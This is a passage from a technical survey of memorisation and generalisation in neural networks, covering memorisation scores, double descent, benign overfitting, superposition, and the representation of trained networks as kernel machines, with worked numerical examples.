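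Feldman and Zhang also trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed representation had placed the unusual images close to others of their class, so the last layer could label them correctly without being trained on them. Most of the memorising therefore happens before the last layer, in the part of the network that determines which images count as similar.

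### How much the effect matters

Arpit and colleagues found that some regularisers make random labels harder to fit with little loss of accuracy on real ones, which suggests that networks can do without memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of those regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they must have memorised many real labels. Only two of the regularisers left some training images unfitted, and with those two, test accuracy rose and fell with the ability to fit random labels. A network can therefore lose much of its ability to memorise 50,000 random labels and still have enough to memorise the rare examples in real data.

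Differentially private training gives a more direct test, because it formally limits how much any single example can change the model. Feldman cites accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. The method restricts everything a network learns from an example, so the whole loss of accuracy can't be attributed to labels it failed to memorise. But the loss is larger for rare subgroups, as the long-tail argument predicts. Feldman and Zhang warn that compressing a model may have the same uneven effect.

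The removal test has given similar results outside image classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated it on three language tasks and found that removing the most memorised examples reduced test accuracy markedly more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) deliberately made some kinds of data rare and found that these got high memorisation scores. It also argues that a memorised rare feature can help with new combinations that include it. If so, counting test images that resemble a single training image would understate the benefit of memorisation.

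A more basic objection is that Feldman's score measures generalisation rather than memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reaches this conclusion after measuring memorisation by how accurately a network predicts random labels attached to its training images. On CIFAR-100, this measure did not correlate with Feldman's score. The paper also concludes that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly linked.

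The first conclusion is largely right. Large networks fit nearly all their training labels, so the first term of the score is close to 1, and the score is roughly the chance that a network trained without the example gets it wrong. Feldman and Zhang say much the same. But this doesn't weaken the long-tail argument, which is about the labels a network can't learn from other examples. Accuracy on random labels measures something else, since an ordinary photograph may be as easy to store as a strange one.

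A more practical weakness is that the score can't distinguish a valuable rare example from a mistake. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual bee and a photograph of a bus labelled "bee" can both score close to 1, so the score alone is no reason to keep or delete an example. According to *APEX* (2026), D'souza and colleagues found in 2021 that unusual and noisy examples behave differently during training, so further measurements may help tell them apart.

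Whether a learner should fit its training data closely can depend on the amount of noise and how the true parameters are distributed, as well as on the frequencies. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, show this for linear models with more parameters than the data can determine. They derive conditions under which the best predictions require a nearly exact fit, and others under which such a fit makes predictions worse.

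### Rules and facts

Feldman's rare examples are worth storing because they help a model predict similar cases. Other information is worth storing even though it helps with nothing else. The past tense of "jump" follows a rule that covers thousands of other verbs, but "went" has to be learned separately, as do most of the facts that people expect from language models. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, ask when one model can learn both rules and facts.

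Their training set contains n random inputs, each a list of d numbers. With probability 1 − ε, an input's label follows a rule, which is the sign (+1 or −1) of a fixed weighted sum of its numbers. With probability ε, the input is a fact, and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The training data doesn't mark which inputs are facts. Farné and colleagues measure two errors, the share of facts the model gets wrong and the share of new inputs on which its prediction differs from the rule's.

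The learner cannot distinguish these data from rule-based labels with a fraction ε/2 flipped by noise. In the usual theory of noisy data, forgetting a flipped label does not count as an error, but here it does.

A linear model, with one weight for each input number, can't do well on both the rule and the facts. If it learned the rule exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule. Weaker regularisation lets it fit more of the facts but pulls its weights away from the rule.

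Excess parameters help by giving the facts somewhere else to go. Farné and colleagues pass the input through a large number of fixed random features and train only the weights on those features. As the number of features grows, both errors can be low at once, and the model approaches one based on a kernel K(ρ). Here ρ is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for inputs at right angles. Two different random inputs with many coordinates are nearly at right angles, so only two properties of the kernel matter:

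rule part = K′(0), fact part = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0).

The rule part is the slope of the kernel at 0, and it lets the model fit a weighted sum, as a linear model does. The fact part is the similarity an input has to itself beyond what a straight line with that slope would give. This part acts almost exactly like the exact-match kernel of a Q-table, so the model is in effect a linear rule plus a lookup table.

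Any kernel with a fact part above zero can store every fact if regularisation is weak enough. What this does to the rule depends on the balance between the two parts. If the fact part is too small, fitting the facts distorts the rule, and the regularisation that would repair the rule makes the model forget facts. If it is too large, the model stores too much of the rule-based data as though they were facts and learns the rule less well. When training minimises squared error, the best balance is

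fact part / rule part = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

For ε = 10%, the ratio should be 0.94, and it rises as facts become more common. Random features made from hinge units have a ratio of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for those made from a smooth S-shaped curve. This helps to explain why the hinge units did much better on both tasks together.

At the best ratio, the kernel model gets every fact right and also reaches the lowest error on new inputs that this kind of training allows. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per coordinate, that error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. A well-regularised linear model also reaches 20.8%, but only by forgetting facts, whereas the kernel model stores them without any increase in error. With the hinge loss, another common training objective, the best ratio for storing facts is close to the best ratio for predicting new inputs, but not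 identical.

As the number of examples n grows, the kernel model's error on the rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than the best possible error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 100 times as much data, the kernel model's error falls by a factor of 10, while the best possible error falls by a factor of 100. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network could match the faster rate and still remember the facts.

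They also tested networks that learn their own features, using CIFAR-10 images. Of the 6,144 training images, 1,228 were cars with random labels, and the rest were cats and dogs with their true labels. After training, they froze each network's representation and refitted the last layer with different amounts of regularisation. When regularised to classify new cats and dogs as well as possible, a network with random, untrained features failed to reproduce a substantial share of the car labels. A trained two-layer network missed fewer, and a trained four-layer network with about as many parameters reproduced them all.

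Something other than depth may explain the four-layer network's result, as Farné and colleagues acknowledge. The task was also easier than the one in their theoretical model in one respect, because every fact was an image of a car and every rule-based image showed a cat or a dog. A network could therefore identify the exceptions from the images themselves, whereas nothing about the verb "go" indicates that its past tense is irregular.

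## How test error behaves past the point of exact fit

Farné and colleagues' kernel model could store both a rule and a list of facts because it had far more features than it needed to fit the rule well. The trade-off between bias and variance is the classical statistical argument against such large models.

### Bias and variance

Suppose we train the same kind of model on many training sets from the same source. Its predictions for any one new input will vary. The bias is the gap between their average and the true value, and the variance is their average squared distance from that average. For squared error,

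expected test error = bias² + variance + noise in the test readings.

The five noisy readings of the rule y = x illustrate the trade-off. The figures below are averages over the four points halfway between neighbouring readings and over all possible values of the noise. The flat line predicts the mean of the five readings everywhere.

| Model | Coefficients | Bias² | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
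| Flat line | 1 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Degree-four polynomial | 5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The flat line is too rigid to follow the rule, and the polynomial follows the noise. As a model gains parameters, its bias falls and its variance rises, so test error traces a U. The classical advice is to stop adding parameters at the bottom of the U. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error can fall while variance is still rising, so a test error curve alone can't confirm this explanation.

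Only one polynomial of degree four fits five readings exactly. At any higher degree, infinitely many do, and some are much better than others. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) shows a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, that passes through every training point and stays close to the true curve.

### A second descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues measured test error past the point of exact fit. They trained a series of models on 10,000 MNIST images. Each model was a weighted sum of N fixed random waves, and training adjusted only the weights. For small N, test error followed the usual U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough waves to fit every training image and classified new digits no better than chance. With more waves, the error fell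 again and ended up below the lowest point of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

Test error also fell again past the point of exact fit in other models. A network with one hidden layer had to match ten outputs for each of 4,000 images, or 40,000 numbers in all. It fit them exactly at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. In random forests, test error fell and then rose as single trees grew large enough to fit the data, then fell again as the forest averaged more such trees.

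By the same count, ImageNet would require about a billion parameters. Fitting the labels alone must take fewer, since Inception V3 has far fewer than a billion parameters and fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels.

Wilson objects to calling any of this a mystery of deep learning, because it also occurs in linear models and the physicist Manfred Opper described it about three decades ago. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked it because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularisation, which can flatten the peak.

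### Network size, training time and more data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the peak in modern networks by training residual networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the labels wrong. Test error peaked at the width where the network could only just fit its training set. Changes that made fitting harder, such as more wrong labels, more images or data augmentation, moved the peak towards larger networks. Averaging several networks reduced test error a great deal near the peak, which suggests that much of the error there is variance.

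With correct labels, the peak in test error shrank to a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on CIFAR-100, so the peak can occur without wrong labels. Any pattern that the model cannot represent can act like noise.

Longer training also lets a network fit more examples. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with nearly zero error. They conjecture that raising this number can increase test error only when it is close to the size of the training set. The hypothesis is informal because they have no principled way to decide what counts as "nearly zero" or "close".

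When networks were trained with 20% wrong labels, the way test error changed over time depended on their size. In small networks, which never fitted the data exactly, test error kept falling throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which barely reached an exact fit, it fell and then rose. In large networks it fell, rose as the fit became exact, and fell again. With 10% wrong labels, the final error could be lower than the first minimum. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reproduces this fall, rise and second fall using wrong labels, and studies it together with grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy.

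More data can also hurt, because a model that fits a small training set easily may only just fit a larger one. For some sizes of translation model, Nakkiran and colleagues got worse results with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. For some convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four times as many images brought no improvement.

Practitioners seldom see the peak in test error. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, it appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the peak is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. It also questions whether the number of parameters is a good measure of complexity. If it isn't, the shape of the curve would depend partly on what is plotted on the horizontal axis.

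### The shortest exact fit

Linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of features, shows why error peaks and then falls. Suppose the true value is the sum of two features, and we have two training examples. The first has features (1, 1) and true value 2, but the measured value is 2.1. The second has features (1, 1.1) and true value 2.1, but the measured value is 2.0.

Only one pair of weights, 3.1 and −1, fits both readings. For a new input (1, −1), whose true value is 0, the model predicts 4.1. An error of 0.1 in each reading has led to an error of 4.1 in the prediction.

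We now add a third feature that has nothing to do with the answer. It happens to be 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. Infinitely many sets of weights fit both wrong readings exactly. The minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, is about 0.98, 1.02 and 0.10. The third weight adds about 0.1 to the prediction for the first example and subtracts about 0.1 from the prediction for the second, which accounts for nearly all of the noise. The prediction for the new input becomes 0.06 or −0.14, depending on its third feature.

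The error with two features was large because the readings were noisy, the training inputs hardly differed in their second feature, and the new input differed from them a lot in that feature. *Double Descent Demystified* (ICLR Blogposts) likewise traces the peak in test error in linear regression to three factors, and finds that removing any one of them eliminates the peak.

In least-squares regression, gradient descent that starts with all weights at 0 ends at the minimum-norm solution, even without an explicit penalty on the norm. Each step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights always remain a weighted sum of training inputs. Only one exact fit has that form, and it is the minimum-norm solution. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give this short proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

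Adding features gives more exact fits to choose from, so the smallest weight norm among them can fall. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with random hinge units. With 40 units, the weight norm was about 695 and the curve was jagged, while with 4,000 units the norm was about 159 and the curve looked much smoother. A larger model can thus give a simpler function. Wilson similarly notes that larger models in the second descent can be compressed into shorter descriptions.

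### When the second descent beats the first

Hastie and colleagues calculated the whole curve for isotropic features, which are independent of one another and equally variable. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of examples n, let r² be the sum of the squared true weights, and let σ² be the variance of the noise. As both numbers grow, the excess error, meaning the squared error beyond unavoidable noise, approaches

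σ²γ / (1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Below γ = 1 there is only variance, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Above γ = 1, the first term is bias and the second is variance. The bias arises because the fitted weights are a weighted sum of the n training inputs. They can only reach n of the directions in which the true weights might point, so the model misses a share 1 − 1/γ of the signal. The variance falls as γ increases because the noise spreads over more weights.

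The table uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1. Its second column gives the number of examples if there are 1,000 features.

| γ | Examples | Bias² | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 500 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

A model that always predicts 0 has an excess error of 5. The best exact fit beyond the peak, at γ ≈ 1.8, has an excess error of 3.47, so the second descent never brings the error as low as it was at γ = 0.5, where it was 1. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (r² ≤ σ²), every exact fit with γ above 1 is worse than always predicting 0.

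The same table shows how more data can hurt. With 1,000 features, going from 500 to 909 examples raises the excess error from 3.5 to 10.45. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case, with a fixed number of features and a growing number of examples.

Larger models do worse here because the true rule depends on every feature equally, so each added feature makes the rule harder to learn. In Belkin's experiments, by contrast, the task stayed the same while the model grew. Hastie and colleagues come closer to that by letting the true rule depend on features the model has not yet been given. Adding features then lowers the bias for a while, and the lowest error can lie beyond the peak. In another version, the features are many noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. Each new feature adds information about those quantities, so the error can keep falling indefinitely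 beyond the peak.

With isotropic features, ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) gives a lower error than the minimum-norm fit at every γ if the penalty is well chosen. When some relevant features are missing, ridge regression does best near γ = 1, where the unpenalised fit does worst. An exact fit is therefore not an advantage in itself, though the best penalty does shrink to zero when the features are many measurements of a few hidden quantities.

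### Where the noise goes

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when a minimum-norm fit can absorb all the noise in its training labels and still predict almost as well as possible. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along those directions, from largest to smallest, and define

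r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

Both are ways to count the directions that remain after the k strongest. If the remaining ones are equally strong, both formulas give their exact number, and if a few dominate, the counts are lower. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Up to constant factors, noise then adds

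σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

to the test error. The first part is the usual cost of estimating k\* weights from n examples, and the second is the cost of storing the noise in the remaining directions.

Suppose there are 100 examples, five strong directions with variance 1, and 10,000 weak ones with variance 0.001. Then k\* is 5 and R₅ is 10,000, so the noise adds about 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 6% of σ² to the test error.

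Fitting the noise exactly adds little test error because the weak directions barely carry it from one input to another. To compare two inputs in these directions, we multiply their coordinates and add up the products. The total is about 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 when an input is compared with itself, but only about 0.1, with a random sign, when it is compared with a different input, because most of the products cancel. So if a set of weak weights adds ε to the prediction at one training input, it adds only about ε/100, up or down, at a new one. The noise from 100 examples has random signs, so it adds up to about a tenth of its usual size at the new input. The square of this is 1% of σ², which is the second part of the formula.

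The fitted model combines a smooth predictor, which uses the five strong directions, with a narrow spike at each training point that fits the noise there. The fact part of Farné and colleagues' kernel served the same purpose as these spikes. What the model stores for a single example has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs.

Overfitting stops being benign if the weak directions are too few or too strong. With as many equally strong directions as examples, the fit can't absorb the noise harmlessly, and the excess error stays above a fixed share of σ². If the 10,000 weak directions had a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.001, they could still absorb the noise, but the minimum-norm fit would put most of the signal into the spikes as well. The last row of the isotropic table shows the same failure, where the variance term of the error is only 0.11 but the bias term is 4.5.

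For overfitting to be benign under a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, the rate at which the variances fall must lie in a narrow range. Bartlett and colleagues show that when the variances have the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. Variances that fall like 1/k², for instance, fall too fast. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples.

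The theorem also assumes that the true relationship is linear. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the minimum-norm fit in regression generally does not approach the best linear predictor, even when the variances are ideal. Bartlett and colleagues say that their result does not apply directly to deep networks. Very wide networks behave like linear models with features fixed by the starting parameters, but even they do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Most networks also learn their features.

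### Storing examples, then storing features

Test error alone doesn't show what a model has stored on either side of the peak. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained models small enough that their internal representations could be plotted. Each input was a list of 10,000 features, with an average of about ten active, treated as a vector and scaled to a standard length. Each model reduced this list to two numbers, a point in the plane, and was trained to reconstruct the list from that point.

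A model cannot store all 10,000 features in two numbers, but it can store more than two because features are rarely active together. It can give several features different directions in the plane and use a negative offset to suppress weak responses from neighbouring directions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to compress inputs with 10,000 features to two numbers and then reconstruct them. The inputs were their own targets, so there were no wrong labels. With small training sets, the training examples formed a regular polygon in the plane, with one corner for each example, while the directions of the features showed no pattern. With 5,000 examples or more, five features formed a pentagon and the model mostly ignored the rest. The researchers describe the first regime as storing data points in superposition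 and the second as storing features. Between the two regimes, neither pattern was clear and the test error peaked. The researchers attribute this peak to the unavoidable errors of compressing the inputs to two numbers.

In the first regime, the model is close to a lookup table with a direction for each row. Unlike a lookup table, it also maps every new input to a point in the plane and produces an output for it.

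Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, but his pentagon appeared only at about 20,000 examples. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also varied how often features were active. The models switched to storing features once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training set, regardless of the strength of weight decay. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the model stored that example alongside four features, in place of the fifth.

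Henighan and colleagues call their account naive and expect it to be too simple for real networks. They propose it partly because a language model that used a whole neuron for each memorised passage would waste most of its capacity. Passages that never occur together could instead share neurons through superposition.

### Exact fits that generalise and exact fits that do not

Whether overfitting is benign depends on which exact fit training selects, because some exact fits generalise poorly. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* that such fits exist for almost any data distribution with a minimum distance between the two classes. A network with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can label all N training examples correctly and still not generalise, however large N is.

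Whether an exact fit generalises also depends on the network's width. For any fixed width, there are data distributions on which no exact fit of that width generalises. These distributions have more input coordinates than the network has units in a layer. A first layer with fewer units than coordinates computes too few weighted sums to reflect every change in the input, so the input can change in some direction without affecting the network's answer, even if the correct label changes.

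These results prove only that such networks exist, and training may not find the bad ones. Yu and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that, with enough examples, builds a network that fits the training data exactly and generalises. This network uses many more parameters, on the order of N² times the number of input coordinates.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, ask how well an exact fit predicts if the learner has no preference among the candidates. Their imaginary learner picks at random from all settings of the weights that fit the training data to within a small tolerance. Suppose a small network with d layers of w units can explain the data, and the learner uses a large one with D layers of W units. They prove that, with high probability, the share of new inputs it gets wrong by more than the tolerance is at most about

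wdWD / n,

apart from constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has more than nine million weights.

The argument compares volumes of weight space. A network that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If a share V of all weight settings computes nearly the right function, then settings with an error of ε or more make up at most about e^(−εn)/V of those that fit. These bad settings become rare once εn is well above ln(1/V). V is small, but not too small for the argument to work, because the small network fits inside the large one in a great many ways. The surplus units only have to leave its output unaffected, and most of their weights can take almost any value.

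Random labels have no such small explanation, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them, consistent with what Zhang and colleagues observed. For data with some wrong labels, Madhow and Wang construct a small network that follows the true rule and adds a narrow spike at each wrong label. They use this network only as a step in the proof and don't expect a randomly chosen network to contain such spikes. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, the bound is about that share times the network's width, W. For a network 1,000 units wide with one wrong label in a thousand, the bound is about 1, which is too large to be useful.

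Nobody could run this learner, and gradient descent does not choose uniformly among exact fits. But the theorem shows that when a small network explains the data, a large one can generalise even if the training method has no preference for simple solutions, because fits that generalise badly take up little of the space of exact fits.

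## Trained networks written as weighted sums over training examples

Unlike Madhow and Wang's imaginary learner, gradient descent reaches an exact fit in many small steps. Each step is a sum of terms, one for each training example, so we can add up what each example contributed over the whole of training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, used this to prove that, if the steps are small enough, the output of any model trained this way is a weighted sum over its training examples. The weights depend on how similar each example is to the new input. He concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, a type of model that he said "simply memorizes the data". This is the most general formal argument for the view that trained models look up their answers.

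### Kernel machines

With n training examples, a kernel machine's prediction for a new input x, the query, is

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b.

Training sets the coefficients aᵢ and the constant b. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and the designer usually chooses it in advance. The popular Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as inputs get further apart, so the output for a query far from every training example is close to b. Like the nearest-neighbour rule, a kernel machine keeps some or all of its training examples and compares each query with them, but it adds up their weighted contributions instead of copying the label of the closest one.

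A kernel must be symmetric, so x is as similar to x′ as x′ is to x. It must also equal the dot product of two lists of features, one for each input. To get the dot product, we multiply the two lists number by number and add the results.

### From gradient descent to the formula

Let f(x) be the output of a model with parameters w. The gradient of the output, ∇f(x), lists how quickly the output for x would rise as each parameter increased. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients,

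Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

with both gradients taken at the parameters the model has at time t. If the tangent kernel is large, a small change in the parameters that raises the output for x′ will usually raise the output for x as well. If it is zero, a small step that corrects the output for x′ leaves the output for x alone. Chatterjee and Zielinski's coherence measures a similar overlap, but between the gradients of errors.

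Domingos lets the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that the parameters follow a smooth path, which is called gradient flow. Take the squared error ½(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², and let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be the residual, the amount by which the output for example i is still too low. The parameters then move at the rate

dw/dt = r₁∇f(x₁) + … + rₙ∇f(xₙ).

As they move, the output for the query x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dw/dt. Putting the first equation into this expression turns each product of two gradients into a tangent kernel:

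df(x)/dt = r₁Kₜ(x, x₁) + … + rₙKₜ(x, xₙ).

At every moment, each training example changes the output for x in proportion to its own residual and its tangent kernel with x. Adding up these changes from the start of training to the end gives

final f(x) = starting f(x) + Σ ∫ rᵢKₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

This equation is exact for gradient flow, whatever the model's design. Other error measures only put a different quantity in the place of rᵢ.

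Domingos puts the equation in the form of a kernel machine by defining the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, the tangent kernel added up along the path. The coefficient aᵢ is the average residual of example i during training, weighted by the example's tangent kernel with x. The constant b is the output for x before training.

### A rule and a lookup table from the same formula

For a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. The tangent kernel is therefore the dot product of two inputs, and it doesn't change during training. Suppose the weights start at 0 and the model trains on (1, 0) with the answer 2 and on (1, 1) with the answer 3. Only the weights (2, 1) fit both. Since (2, 1) is the sum of the two inputs, each example's residual must add up to 1 over training. The query (3, 2) has dot products of 3 and 5 with the two examples,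 so the prediction is 3 + 5 = 8.

But this model also computes a rule, twice the first number plus the second, which gives 8 as well. It gives 800 for (300, 200), which is far from both examples. If this rule is the true one, the model has learned it, and the weighted sum is another way of writing it.

With the one-hot features of a Q-table, the dot product is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. Suppose all outputs start at 5, and the training set contains input A with the answer 2 and input B with the answer 9. The residuals add up to −3 for A and 4 for B. The formula gives 5 − 3 = 2 for A, 5 + 4 = 9 for B and 5 for an input C outside the training set. This is an exact lookup table that returns its starting value for an unseen key.

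When inputs share features, an answer stored for one spreads to the others. Suppose A and C share one feature and each also has one of its own. The weights start at 0, and the only training example is A with the answer 2. The dot product of A with itself is 2, and that of A with C is 1. The residuals for A add up to 1 over training, so the prediction for C is 1, half the answer for A. The kernel determines how far each answer spreads, from not at all in the table to almost every input in the linear model.

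### Weights as a superposition of examples

Every step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training examples' gradients to the weights. Domingos therefore describes the final weights as a superposition of the training examples, all stored in the same list of numbers. Running the network on a query then amounts to comparing the query with all the examples at once, which takes no more computation when there are more examples. He thinks this helps explain why networks often seem to replay training examples, and why their accuracy can fall quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example.

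He also doubts the common view that deep networks discover new representations of the data. In his account, the features are the gradients of a function that the network's design fixes in advance, and gradient descent only selects among them.

The linear model shows a problem with the idea of superposition. Training on (1, 0) with the answer 2 and (0, 1) with the answer 1 also ends at the weights (2, 1), but the two terms in the prediction for (3, 2) are then 6 and 2 instead of 3 and 5. So two identical models can have different sums, and nobody could tell from the weights which examples either model was trained on. The formula describes a model's training history, and evaluating it requires the training set and a record of the parameters during training. The formula holds whether or not the finished weights contain information about particular examples.

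An example's term in the sum also differs from the effect of removing the example. In the first training set, (1, 0) contributes 3 to the prediction of 8. A model trained on (1, 1) alone would end at the weights (1.5, 1.5) and predict 7.5. Removing (1, 0) lowers the prediction by only 0.5, because the other example's term grows from 5 to 7.5. Feldman's memorisation score is based on removal, so an example can have a large term in the sum and a low score.

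Inputs can have similar gradients without being similar themselves, as Domingos points out with the peaks of a sine wave. For example, the model f(x) = A sin x has one parameter, A. Its gradient with respect to A is sin x, which is 1 at every peak. If the true function is 3 sin x, training on a single peak sets A to 3, and the model is then right at every other peak, however far away. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that accuracy must fall with distance from the training data.

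The theorem applies equally to a network that has learned modular addition and to one that has memorised random labels, so it can't be used to tell generalisation from memorisation.

### Coefficients that depend on the query

The coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine are fixed, but Domingos notes that his aᵢ and b depend on the query. He considers the difference minor because examples to which the error was more sensitive during training still get larger coefficients.

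An example's coefficient can differ greatly between queries, and for some queries no coefficient works. Suppose training has an early and a late phase, each one unit of time long, and an example has a residual of 1 in the early phase and 0.1 in the late one. One query's tangent kernel with this example is 1 early and 0 late, and another's is 0 early and 1 late. Both queries have a path kernel of 1 with the example, so they count as equally similar to it. But the coefficient is 1 for the first query and 0.1 for the second, so the example contributes ten times as much to the first prediction as to the second. For a third query, with tangent kernels of 1 early and −1 late, the path kernel is 0 but the example contributes 0.9, which no coefficient multiplied by 0 can produce.

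Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also find these coefficients hard to interpret. They prefer to stop one step earlier, at the sum of integrals, and point out that only the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine. The trained network is the accumulated result of many kernel machines, each with a slightly different kernel.

In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) made the coefficients constant for classifiers by treating the final conversion of scores into log probabilities as part of the network. The usual training error is minus the log probability of the correct class, so it falls by 1 whenever that output rises by 1, however well the network already classifies the example.

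The residual still has an effect, however, through the kernel. Once the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient of its log probability is close to 0, so the example's kernel values shrink instead of its coefficient. The kernel depends on the whole history of training.

### Kernels that training changes

How far the formula supports Domingos's doubt about representation learning depends on how much the tangent kernel changes during training. In extremely wide networks, with suitable initial parameters and learning rates, the parameters hardly move and the tangent kernel stays almost constant. This fixed kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Because it does not change, the training data do not influence the network's features, and the coefficients no longer depend on the query, so the network is a true kernel machine added to its initial output.

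A model with three parameters shows how this can fail. Let the input be a pair (p, q) and the output v(u₁p + u₂q). Its tangent kernel for the pairs (p, q) and (p′, q′) is

(u₁p + u₂q)(u₁p′ + u₂q′) + v²(pp′ + qq′).

Suppose v starts at 0.1 and both u's at 0, so that the kernel is 0.01(pp′ + qq′) and the two numbers count equally. Gradient flow on the single example (1, 0) with the answer 1 brings v and u₁ close to 1 and leaves u₂ at 0. The kernel is then about 2pp′ + qq′. The first number counts twice as much as the second because only the first was nonzero in the training example. Both coefficients have also grown at least a hundredfold.

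In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) observed larger changes of this kind. In one task, points on a circle belonged to one class and points in a disk inside it to the other. A point's 100 nearest neighbours by ordinary distance came from both classes. When they ranked neighbours by the tangent kernel, scaled so that every input had a similarity of 1 with itself, the neighbours increasingly came from the point's own class as training went on. In small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, similarity fell to nearly zero between images of different classes and became high between images of the same class.

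Guo and colleagues also cite *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) for the finding that the best practical networks clearly outperform their counterparts with a fixed random kernel. Bell and colleagues conclude from their own kernel values that most terms in a prediction reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation.

Training therefore changes what counts as similar, which is much of what people mean by learning a representation. The network's design does fix in advance which gradients can occur, as Domingos could reply. But it also fixes which functions the network can compute, and we don't usually conclude from this that the network learns nothing from training.

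### Steps of finite size

Real training takes steps of finite size, so the parameters do not follow gradient flow exactly. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and the output w²x. If w is 0.5 and the training example is x = 1 with the answer 1, the output is 0.25, the residual is 0.75, and the gradient of the output with respect to w is 2w = 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the step raises w by 0.2 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.15, and the output rises by 0.1725, to 0.4225. The tangent kernel at the start of the step is 1, so the formula gives a rise of only 0.2 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.15.

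Halving the learning rate reduces this error from 0.0225 to about 0.0056, a quarter of its size. Training then needs about twice as many steps, so the total error roughly halves. Courtois and colleagues prove more generally that the total error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates. For linear regression, the error is zero.

Bell and colleagues remove the error for other models too. Within each step, they keep the training examples' gradients at their starting values, because those values determined the step, and average the query's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. In the example, the query's gradient rises from 1 to 1.3 and averages 1.15, and 0.15 × 1.15 is exactly 0.1725.

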